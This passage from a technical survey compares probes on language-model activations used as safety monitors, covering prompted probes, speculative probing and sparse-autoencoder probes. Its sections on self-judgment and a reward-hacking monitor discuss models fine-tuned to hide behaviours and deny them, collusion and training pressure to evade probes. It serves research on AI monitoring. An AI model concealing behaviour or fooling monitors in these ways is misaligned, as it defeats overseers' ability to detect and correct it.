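Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probes with self-report, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the admitting and denying answers. In one test, a hint led models to change an answer, and the researchers then asked them whether they would have given the same answer without it. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, self-report and the most powerful probe both came close to a perfect AUROC. On the 2-billion-parameter model and the two smaller Nemotron-3 models,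 the probe did better. In two tests of monitoring AI agents, the best probe on each of the three largest models also had higher recall than self-report at a strict threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Replacing the question with learned vectors

An operator can train an input to replace the question instead of searching for a good wording. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) does this with the draft module that many recent models already include to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, this small module predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks the predictions together. The module in Qwen3.5 is a single transformer layer. It combines the full model's last-layer activation with the vector for the next token and can attend to all the preceding text.

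Zhang and colleagues replace the next token's vector with a learned one, called a soft prompt. The draft module turns it into an output vector a, and a linear classifier computes σ(w · a). With several soft prompts, the module runs once for each, combining its previous output with the next learned vector. Training adjusts only the soft prompts and w, which total about 18,000 numbers for five soft prompts on the 27-billion-parameter model.

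Like a written question, a soft prompt gives the network a new position from which to attend to the passage. But it adds very little computation, because it passes through one small layer instead of the full model and the draft module has already stored its intermediate results for the passage.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with two probes that use no added input. The MLP probe is a small neural network that reads only the activation at the last token. The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini, scores every token in several ways and adds up the highest score from each. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the Speculative Probing results use a single soft prompt.

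| Task | Qwen3.5 model | MLP | MultiMax | Speculative Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User request contradicts the system prompt | 9B | 80.2 | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| | 27B | 81.7 | 93.5 | 91.3 |
| Repetitive reasoning | 9B | 89.5 | 87.5 | 91.5 |
| | 27B | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Branched or linear reasoning | 9B | 76.5 | 87.0 | 84.5 |
| | 27B | 74.5 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Unsafe requests in several languages | 9B | 74.1 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
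| | 27B | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 |

Speculative Probing outperforms the MLP probe in every row, but MultiMax outperforms Speculative Probing in five of the eight. The test sets have only 200 to 500 examples, so each figure has a standard error of around two percentage points, and many of the gaps between the two methods could be due to chance. The MLP probe does worst when the evidence is a small part of a long text. In a separate test with personal information inserted into documents of up to 2,048 tokens, an MLP probe on the average activation reached 72%, while both MultiMax and Speculative Probing reached 100%.

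The learned vectors showed a clearer advantage in one test on new data. Zhang and colleagues tested the 9B probes for unsafe requests on a different safety dataset. Speculative Probing with two soft prompts scored 79.0%, about the same as on the original data, while MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%. This test covered only one model and one change of dataset.

The method needs a good draft module and thousands of labelled examples per task. On MiniCPM4.1, whose developers added the module after training the model, the method did worse than the MLP probe at recognizing branched reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not compare soft prompts with a written question on the same model, so it is unknown how much accuracy an operator loses by skipping the full model.

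### Can a model be trusted to judge its own output?

A prompted monitor depends on the model processing the question honestly. Tillman and Mossing warn that training might reward a model for false answers, and that a model might label its own unsafe outputs as safe. The monitoring question could even trigger this behavior, a risk that a probe with no added question avoids.

They reply that prompted probes did well at detecting GPT-4o's false factual answers, a case of a model assessing its own failures. They conclude that the problem has not yet appeared, but acknowledge that nobody had shown the method to work under strong pressure to collude. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that gets an obscure fact wrong usually has nothing to hide, and their template presents the answer as quoted text without identifying it as the model's own.

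A model may judge the same text differently when it is quoted in a user message than when it appears in the model's own turn. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code they had written. The ratings separated working from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99 when the code appeared in a new user message, but 0.92 when it appeared in the model's own previous turn, mainly because the models rated faulty code higher. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. These were written ratings, and a probe might be less affected, but the result is a reason to run a second pass over quoted text instead of adding the question to the live conversation.

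Cooney and colleagues tested deliberate concealment more directly. They fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 versions with hidden behaviors, such as making up academic citations. Each version mentions its behavior in its written reasoning but denies it when asked. The median balanced accuracy of their follow-up probe was 0.65 on these versions, compared with 0.81 on the original models when a prompt told them to lie (guessing gives 0.5). When they used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to produce the same denials for one of the behaviors, accuracy was 0.85. The fine-tuning itself therefore seems to have made the lies harder to detect.

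Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these kinds of hidden behavior and an eighth of their own. Their most powerful probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, had a median AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the probe of Cooney and colleagues. But self-report reached 0.913. It can work even when a model denies its hidden goal every time, because the model can still give the denial a slightly lower probability when it is false. Since self-report did this well without training, the improvement cannot be due only to a larger probe or more training data. The choice of test cases may have contributed, since Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that were also apparent from the model's written reasoning.

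Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the probes. If a developer used a probe's score as a training signal, that would push the model to evade the probe. A follow-up probe's accuracy on today's models is weak evidence of how well it would perform after such training.

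## Do prompts and sparse features work better together than apart?

On harassment detection, Tillman and Mossing's best combination of a question in the prompt and a max-pooled sparse autoencoder (SAE) did only about as well as an SAE probe without a question. Both methods help a probe find information that may be missing at the last token of a passage. The question makes the model carry that information to later tokens, while max-pooling collects it from the tokens where it already is. Using both should improve a probe if they recover different information.

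### Four tasks on one model

Tillman and Mossing ran all their tests on a single snapshot of ChatGPT-4o. For two of their four tasks, detecting harassment and detecting violence, they had 2,610 passages labelled by experts. Many passages are hundreds of tokens long, and they include single messages and multi-turn conversations, in English and other languages, so the collection could also be used for tests on changed data.

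The third task was detecting the model's own wrong answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Wrong answers counted as positive examples. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, chose questions with a single indisputable answer and collected them adversarially against GPT-4's responses. Tillman and Mossing used about 10,000 question-answer pairs, covering roughly 6,000 different questions. *HalluLens* (2025) gives the benchmark's size as 4,326 questions, so Tillman and Mossing may have had a larger version.

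The fourth task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, using a collection that Pang and Lee published in 2005.

For each task, Tillman and Mossing trained probes on increasing numbers of positive examples and measured AUROC on a separate test set. They tuned the strength of the weight penalty separately for raw activations and sparse features. This makes the comparison fairer, since a badly tuned raw probe would have exaggerated the benefit of the autoencoder. They present most results as curves without exact values, so readers can see the direction of a difference more clearly than its size.

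### How the monitors compare as labels increase

With few labels, the prompted probe was the best monitor on most tasks. Its lead over the raw probe narrowed as the training set grew, probably because a raw probe has to find the relevant direction from the labels alone.

The SAE probe needed more labels than the prompted probe, but with enough of them it did about as well. It also outperformed the raw probe on most tasks. The exception was sentiment, where pooling over all tokens hurt the SAE probe when labels were scarce.

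The prompted answer, which uses no labels, was a strong baseline for harassment and violence, though even the raw probe could outperform it with enough training data. On SimpleQA, all the probes clearly beat the prompted answer. The benchmark may explain part of this gap. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4o gets fewer than 40% of the questions right and that models often answer confidently when they should abstain. A model asked whether its own answer is correct is prone to the same overconfidence. A probe trained on graded answers can learn signs of error that the model's Yes or No does not reflect. The probe could also learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, which would be useful for monitoring but wouldn't show that the model knows a particular answer is false.

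These comparisons count only positive examples, but the number of negatives also affects a probe's performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam emails with 1 to 10 positive examples. Using 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives did not change AUROC. An operator who has few harmful examples but many harmless ones might therefore be able to improve a probe without adding a question. None of the probes in that study used a question, so it is unclear whether extra negatives would help a prompted probe as much.

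### Other languages and longer conversations

Tillman and Mossing used the harassment and violence passages to test probes on data that differed from the training data. In one test, they trained the probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. In the other, they trained on single messages and tested on multi-turn conversations. Running both tests for each category gives four comparisons.

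In each, they plotted out-of-distribution AUROC against in-distribution AUROC for a range of training set sizes, and compared monitors that did equally well in distribution. The SAE probe did worse than the raw probe on out-of-distribution data in two of the four comparisons. The prompted probe matched or outperformed the raw probe in all four, and in one the SAE probe generalized about as well as the prompted probe. The weakness of SAE probes was clearest on new languages, while the monitors performed more similarly on conversations.

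Comparing monitors at equal in-distribution AUROC is a good way to find out whether a monitor depends on patterns that don't transfer, but it doesn't determine which monitor to use with a fixed number of labels. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 labels give an SAE probe an AUROC of 0.90 in distribution and 0.84 on new languages, and give a raw probe 0.86 and 0.82. With 500 labels, the raw probe reaches 0.90 and 0.87. The raw probe therefore generalizes better when both have an in-distribution AUROC of 0.90, but an operator with only 200 labels would do better with the SAE probe on both kinds of data.

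Later work supports the finding that prompted probes generalize well. For *Prompted to Discriminate*, researchers at the security company Zenity used 13 collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in other text) and harmless requests. They left one collection at a time out of the training data, then measured how well the probe separated that collection's malicious prompts from a fixed pool of harmless ones. Nine collections contained malicious prompts, so testing three models gave 27 comparisons. Adding an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign improved the last-token probe in 22 of them. The average gain in AUROC was 0.038 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe without an instruction already averaged 0.94.

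A classification instruction may help the probe on Gemma by making the direction from harmless to malicious prompts more similar across sources of attacks. The average cosine between sources rose from 0.18 without added text to 0.90 with the instruction. A direction computed from the other sources then separated a new source's malicious prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. This can't be the whole explanation, because on Llama such directions already transferred to new sources with an AUROC of 0.93 without added text, yet Llama's probe gained the most from the instruction.

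### The test of the combination

Tillman and Mossing combined prompts with sparse features by putting the question after the passage and applying the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the resulting activations. They trained one probe on max-pooled features and another on the last token's pre-activations, their two most successful ways of using the SAE. They compared both with a prompted probe on raw activations and a max-pooled SAE probe without the question. They showed results only for harassment, as an illustration.

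The max-pooled SAE probe without a question roughly matched the stronger of the two combinations. An operator who had trained that probe would therefore have gained almost nothing by switching to a combination, which processes extra tokens in every check.

A linear probe on last-token pre-activations is still a linear probe on the same activation that the prompted probe reads, which makes the result for these pre-activations less surprising. The autoencoder can make a good direction easier to find, but it can't add information. Only the max-pooled combination tests whether information from other tokens improves a prompted probe.

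That combination may have done worse because of how its features were pooled. A question about harassment contains the word "harassment", and a feature for harassment might well be active on that word, whatever the passage is about. Suppose the feature's value on that word is 5, and its highest value within the passage is 4 if the passage is harassing and 0 if it is harmless. If pooling includes the question's tokens, the pooled value is 5 in both cases and the feature no longer separates them. Pooling only over the passage, and adding the features at the last token as separate inputs, would avoid this. If that version did better, the pooling method would partly explain why the gains did not combine.

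Adding the model's own answer to the prompted probe's output also did not help, nor did adding labelled examples to the prompt.

In a short summary of their work, Tillman and Mossing write that combining "just asking the model" with probing outperforms either alone. They are referring to the prompted probe on raw activations, without a sparse autoencoder.

### Why the gains might overlap

Tillman and Mossing propose that both additions collect the same information, the summaries that the model may already have formed at a few tokens within the passage. They cite Orgad and colleagues, who found in 2024 that information about whether an answer is true tends to be concentrated at the exact tokens of the answer. If this explanation is right, a probe that already gets this information from one addition gains little from the other.

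Similar AUROCs are weak evidence that prompts and sparse features capture the same information. Two monitors can both score 0.95 but make mistakes on different passages, in which case averaging their scores would usually help. They can also reach the same ceiling using different information. If experts disagree about which passages count as harassment, no monitor can match the labels perfectly, and a combination would stop improving at that point too. Finally, on a test set with 100 harassing and 400 harmless passages, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a modest gain from combining monitors could go undetected.

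Researchers can still test one prediction of the explanation without a sparse autoencoder. If pooling and a question collect the same information, a question should help a pooled probe less than a probe at the last token. *Prompted to Discriminate* includes both kinds of probe. The table shows average AUROC over the nine collections with malicious prompts. The pooled probe is an attention probe trained on raw activations, and the instruction is to classify the input as malicious or benign.

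| Model | Last token, no instruction | Last token, instruction | Pooled, no instruction | Pooled, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.953 |

On Llama, the instruction alone adds 0.039 and pooling alone adds 0.031. Together they add 0.056, about 80% of the sum. The share is similar on Gemma, so the two gains overlap on both models, but far from completely. On Qwen, the gains add up fully, but all the differences there are tiny. Across four kinds of pooled probe, five different added texts and two layers per model, the added text improved AUROC in 110 of 120 cases.

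This doesn't contradict the result for harassment, because the probes and test data are different. Testing on unfamiliar collections also leaves more room for improvement. Some of the gain has nothing to do with the question. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the ocean raised the pooled probe's score on Llama from 0.928 to 0.944, although it didn't improve the last-token probe. Combining the methods can also be worse than using the instruction alone. On Gemma, with the same instruction, a probe that averaged over all tokens reached 0.933, while the last-token probe reached 0.949.

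*Prompted to Discriminate* also tests an instruction to label the input as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters mean. On Llama and Gemma, its average AUROC was about the same as that of the instruction that named malicious and benign inputs. This result is harder to explain if a question works by specifying which summaries the model should retrieve, because an instruction with no topic should then help much less. The researchers leave open whether being asked to classify makes every property of the input easier to read, or whether the models classify harmfulness by default. Repeating the test with a target such as sentiment could separate these possibilities.

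### What would test it directly

Researchers could test this explanation directly by editing the activations at the passage's tokens to remove the features that an SAE probe relies on, then letting the model process the question. If the question makes the model retrieve the same information that max-pooling collects, the prompted probe should become much less accurate. As a control, they could remove unrelated features that are equally active.

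Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, ran an experiment with some of these elements. They replayed records of AI agents through the small model Gemma 2 2B and trained probes to detect prompt injections from its activations, without asking the model a question. They then asked the model whether an injection had occurred, and pushed the activation at the question's final token along a direction built from the features the probe relied on. With features from standard sparse autoencoders, the push barely changed the difference between the Yes and No logits, or moved it the wrong way. With features designed to stay active over many tokens, the push had a larger and more consistent effect.

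This is mild evidence that a model's answer doesn't depend on the same features as an SAE probe. But Luo and colleagues intervened after the model had processed the question, so they did not test whether the question retrieves information from earlier tokens. They also measured the model's answer, and a prompted probe can detect information that doesn't affect the answer.

Comparing the directions that different probes learn could be misleading, although it would be easier. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model is being evaluated, using 36 pairs of prompt wordings around identical task texts. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, although they were meant to represent the same concept. A low cosine between a prompted probe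 and an SAE probe could therefore be due to the wording alone.

### What the experiment leaves open

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the test of prompts and sparse features together. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared SAE probes with several other probes but trained none of them on activations from a monitoring question. *Prompted to Discriminate* covers prompts and pooling on three models but not sparse autoencoders. The finding that the two gains aren't additive therefore comes from one model and one published category. The sentiment results show that the best monitor can vary by task.

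Comparing probes by AUROC could also miss a benefit. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, the instruction using the letters A and B and the one using "malicious" and "benign" had nearly the same average AUROC on Llama. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, naming the real classes raised recall by 19.6 percentage points, while using the letters lowered it by 8.4. Prompted SAE probes might differ from simpler alternatives in the same way, and a plot of AUROC would not show it.

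Tillman and Mossing also left out some important comparisons, including an attention probe, which can pool over tokens without an autoencoder, and a model fine-tuned as a dedicated classifier. They mention anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best monitors for harassment and violence. An operator with enough data to train such a model for each category may not need either prompts or sparse features.

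They also spent little effort on the prompt's wording and did not let the model reason before answering, so they suspect that their results underestimate the prompted answer. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps models detect unsafe text and unsupported answers, comparing models that answered immediately with models that reasoned first. Reasoning improved overall accuracy but usually lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, recall at that rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%.

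The loss came from overconfidence. In one case, the model initially gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% as it reasoned. No threshold can exclude such a message without also excluding most of the harmful ones. Averaging the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each, so Chegini and colleagues did find a useful combination of two monitors.

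## Do sparse autoencoder probes detect more than ordinary probes on familiar data?

When the test passages come from the same collection as the training passages, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe usually detects no more than a good probe on raw activations. An autoencoder can't add information to the activations, but its features could make a good direction easier to find from few labels, and pooling them across tokens could capture information that the last token lacks. Tillman and Mossing found that their SAE probe outperformed a raw probe on most tasks, but SAE probes had no average advantage in the largest comparison of the two designs.

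### The favorable results

Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless requests related to bioweapons. On a small 18-layer model, max-pooled autoencoder features matched raw activations on the synthetic test sets, or perhaps did slightly better. On Claude 3 Sonnet, with an autoencoder of one million features, max-pooled features did best on the synthetic sets, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The human-written prompts are more like a deployed monitor's input, but they are not strictly familiar data because the classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts.

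Training the autoencoder on extra biology text improved the classifier's scores on every test set except the human one. Scores also improved when the classifier's data used the same "Human" and "Assistant" tags as the model's and autoencoder's training text.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the autoencoder's reconstruction error, h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the features leave out. It did about as well as a classifier on the features or on the full activation. Adding its predictions to the features closed the gap where features alone had done worse. The autoencoder had therefore left out information useful for the task. Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage may be responsible, because it leaves part of each active feature in the error. They describe this work as preliminary and call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy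 matters most.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a clearer advantage. They used public autoencoders for three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. Instead of taking each feature's maximum, they added up its values over all tokens and reduced the total to a yes or no:

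bᵢ = 1 if Σₜ fᵢ(t) > 1, and 0 otherwise

A logistic regression then used these ones and zeros for every feature in the autoencoder, rather than a selected subset. Gallifant and colleagues measured F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive). In toxicity detection, the SAE probe scored 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, while a probe on the last token's raw activations scored 0.80 to 0.85.

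The advantage was less consistent in a broader comparison that included training on one language and testing on another. The SAE probe had the highest peak scores, but its scores also varied the most, and the raw probe was competitive. A small selection of features had a higher average score than the full set.

Gallifant and colleagues also predicted whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer a factual question correctly. A classifier using the 2-billion-parameter model's features, computed from the question, did nearly as well as one using the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. This classifier may mostly detect hard questions, since the smaller model's features carry no direct information about which facts the larger model has learned.

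The main weakness of this evidence is that the SAE probe used every token while the raw probe used only the last, so the comparison doesn't show how much of any benefit came from sparse features and how much came from pooling across tokens.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether SAE probes help someone who already has other good methods. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks range from ones that are easy for a language model, such as checking whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as judging from a headline whether the story ran on the front page. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

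Most of the experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where raw probes worked best. Five methods read this activation directly:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activation's leading principal components
- nearest neighbors, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training activations
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
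- a small neural network

The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the classes. The features came from three autoencoders, which had about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features.

Kantamneni and colleagues call their test the "quiver of arrows", with each method being one arrow. An operator cannot choose a method by its test score, because on real traffic that score is unknown. The operator can hold back some labelled examples as validation data and choose the method that does best on them. If V(p) is the validation AUROC of method p and T(p) is its test AUROC, the gain from having SAE probes is:

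gain = T(p with the highest V among all methods) − T(p with the highest V among raw methods)

Suppose the best raw method scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test set, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. The operator picks the SAE probe, and the gain is 0.87 − 0.89 = −0.02. The gain is zero whenever a raw method scores highest in validation, however badly the SAE probes do. It is positive only if an SAE probe scores highest in validation and then does better than the best raw method on the test set.

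This procedure could put SAE probes at a disadvantage, because adding several of them makes it more likely that one will do well in validation by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by comparing the best SAE probe directly with the best raw method, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

### Plentiful, scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe was selected on validation performance for only 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered average test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no advantage with this much data, so they tested three harder conditions.

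The scarce-data experiments used 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024. At the smallest sizes, several methods often had a perfect validation score, and ties went to the SAE probe. This rule created many opportunities for the SAE probe to improve results when labels were few, but the average gain was still not meaningfully positive.

To test class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in both the training and test data. Validation selected SAE probes more often at the extremes, again with no average benefit. This condition is the closest to monitoring, where harmful messages are rare, although positives may make up far less than 5% of the messages in deployment.

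To study label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels and tested the probes on correct ones. Flipping labels also makes validation scores unreliable, so they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression on raw activations. The SAE probe did better on some datasets but worse on average, and it performed poorly as the noise increased.

The averages don't show the real differences between datasets. In each of these conditions, the SAE probe was the chosen or better method on as many as 40 datasets in some settings. But an operator can benefit only by identifying those datasets in advance, and validation scores did not identify them reliably enough to raise the average.

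The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of autoencoders, apart from a few datasets on which SAE probes did unusually well. The main comparisons used at most 128 features, which may have understated what SAE probes can do, because their performance kept rising with the number of features. Tyagi and Heimersheim read the same results as showing that improvement tapers off only at around 512 features, and Tillman and Mossing used 1,000.

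### How the baseline decides the result

In these tests, both kinds of probe used only the last token. To explain why earlier work had been more favorable, Kantamneni and colleagues max-pooled the features over all tokens. They also gave the raw side a method that can use every token, an attention probe. It has two learned vectors, q and v, each as long as an activation:

score = Σₜ αₜ (v · hₜ), where αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

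The vector v gives each token a score, like the weights of an ordinary linear probe. The vector q determines how much each score counts through the weights αₜ, which add up to 1. If q is zero, every token counts equally and the result is the average score. If q · h is much higher at one token than at the others, the result is close to that token's score.

For "Bob punches Joe", suppose that q · h is 0 at "Bob", 3 at "punches" and 0 at "Joe", and that v · h is −1, 4 and −0.5. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the passage scores about 3.6. A plain average of the three token scores would be about 0.8, and a probe on the last token would give −0.5. The attention probe can find the violent word without an autoencoder. Each Gemma-2-9B activation has 3,584 numbers, so q and v together have 7,168.

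In this experiment, SAE probes using last-token features beat probes on raw activations on 2.2% of the datasets. SAE probes using max-pooled features won on 19.6%, but the raw-activation probes were still limited to the last token. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation methods could also use attention probes and validation chose between the pooled and last-token versions for both SAE and raw-activation methods.

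These percentages come from a small sample. Kantamneni and colleagues describe it as 60 random datasets, but their table of scores lists 46, and the three percentages exactly match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The attention probe therefore removed the SAE probes' advantage on about five datasets. On many of the others, SAE probes could improve little, since a raw probe on the last token already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46.

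The scores are more informative than the number of wins. The table below gives the AUROC on six of the datasets, using an autoencoder with an L0 of 408, and the average over all 46.

| Task | Raw, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Raw, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweet | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
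| Text is about someone's beliefs | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Correct solution to a practical problem | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |
| Average over 46 datasets | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

On hate speech, the task most like content monitoring, the max-pooled SAE probe beats the last-token raw probe by 0.066. Most of that lead probably comes from using all the tokens rather than from sparse features, since the attention probe, which also uses all the tokens, does even better.

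Max-pooling lowers performance on the last two tasks, which depend on how parts of the text relate to one another. Pooling discards those relations, while the model's activations at the last token may encode them. Because of these two tasks, the pooled SAE probe has a lower average than the simplest raw probe, despite large gains on some other tasks.

### Very few positive examples

Sparse features should help most when an operator has only a few harmful examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this by training 13 kinds of probe on as few as one positive example. Twelve paired one of three methods (a linear probe on raw activations, an SAE probe, or a comparison with each class's average activation) with one of four ways of pooling tokens. The thirteenth was an attention probe. The tasks were to detect spam with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B.

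SAE probes did not stand out as better than the other probes. Extra negative examples, which helped the best spam probes, also helped on the honesty task. Using 340 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.055 with 1 to 10 positives, but by only 0.007 with 50 to 150 positives.

The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to write additional spam emails based on the real ones. On average, the five best probes improved most when the number of spam emails was doubled, with AUROC rising by 0.026, and got worse when there were 10 or 20 times as many. SAE probes kept improving even with those larger increases. The selected SAE features may have responded less to the generated emails' repetitive style, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

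The main results use probe settings fixed in advance, because someone with only three positive examples can't spare any for validation. This is realistic, but it means the comparison between probes depends on how well the fixed settings suit each one. The SAE probes used 1,024 features and an L1 penalty, while the raw linear probes used an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength.

### A reward-hacking monitor without a raw baseline

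Some later work uses SAE features in a monitor without testing whether they are needed. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how answers are scored instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two.

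The monitor encodes activations from the last four layers with autoencoders of 8,000 features each. It standardizes the features, compresses them with principal component analysis and applies a logistic regression at every token. The final score is the average over tokens and layers. The classifier learned to distinguish the model trained only on ordinary instructions from the one trained only on reward hacking, so each answer was labeled by which model produced it rather than by its content.

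Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 on the models trained with some reward hacking, including mixtures the monitor had not seen. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model hacked. If GPT-4o labelled 90% of a model's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.95.

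The reward hacking study did not include a probe trained on raw activations, so its results show that a classifier on SAE features can detect reward hacking but not that the autoencoder improved detection. Compressing the features also removes much of the interpretability that might otherwise justify using an autoencoder, because each input to the classifier mixes many features.

### Would better autoencoders make better probes?

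SAE probes might do badly because current autoencoders are poor, in which case better training should help. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identified and corrected one defect. In many models, a few activation values are enormous at certain tokens. As a result, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in activations.

When one direction accounts for most of the variance in a model's activations, an autoencoder can get an excellent reconstruction score by rebuilding that direction and reconstructing the rest poorly. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also used different features to rebuild the dominant direction.

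The correction removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back after reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9%. In the models with the defect, the features that most influenced predictions became much more consistent between training runs.

Probes hardly benefited from using sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four tasks covering sentiment, emotion and news topics. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for four of the eight models, and "standard" and "corrected" refer to the autoencoder. All the probes use averages over the first 64 tokens.

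| Model | Raw | 20 features, standard | 20 features, corrected | 100 features, standard | 100 features, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

With 20 features, the correction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The raw probe outperformed both kinds of SAE probe throughout, by 0.9 to 4.2 points even with 100 features. The raw and SAE probes pooled the same way, so pooling cannot explain this gap. The limited number of features could explain part of it, since going from 20 to 100 raised the SAE probes' accuracy by about three to four points. The autoencoders were also small, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and were trained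 on only five million tokens.

Other attempts to improve the features had similarly small effects on probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found that probes did slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced the encoder's quick estimate of feature values with DL-FISTA, which searches for good values separately for each activation. Across eight text datasets, this raised average accuracy to 92.38%, compared with 92.21% for both the ordinary SAE probe and the raw probe. The improvement over the raw probe is about the size of that probe's standard error, 0.16 points.

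*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested probes on directions from the unembedding matrix, which a language model uses to turn its final activation into logits. These directions require no autoencoder training. On four datasets with Gemma 3 4B, the probes kept 92% to 100% of the trained autoencoder's accuracy above chance, and matched it when both used 50 features. For ordinary tasks such as recognizing news topics or languages, directions already in the model may therefore provide much of what an SAE probe achieves.

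*SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated synthetic activations from a known set of features and tested how well different methods detected each one. Raw probes had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. An autoencoder can therefore fall well short of a supervised probe even when the activations really are built from sparse features. The raw probes had labels for each feature and well over a million training activations, so these results are weak evidence about how the methods compare when data is scarce.

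A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about Kantamneni and colleagues' results, argued that even an ideal autoencoder, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every feature, might classify known concepts no better than a raw probe trained directly for them, though it would be extremely valuable for understanding how a model works. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. Their negative result is therefore strong evidence about classifying known concepts but much weaker evidence about discovering unknown ones.

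### Why the studies disagree

Pooling and the choice of baseline explain some of the disagreement between Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues, but not necessarily all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting features to ones and zeros, with the same threshold of 1, made their pooled SAE probes worse. But they took each feature's maximum and kept 128 features, while Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature's values and kept every feature. The test therefore does not rule out that the combination Gallifant and colleagues used works better.

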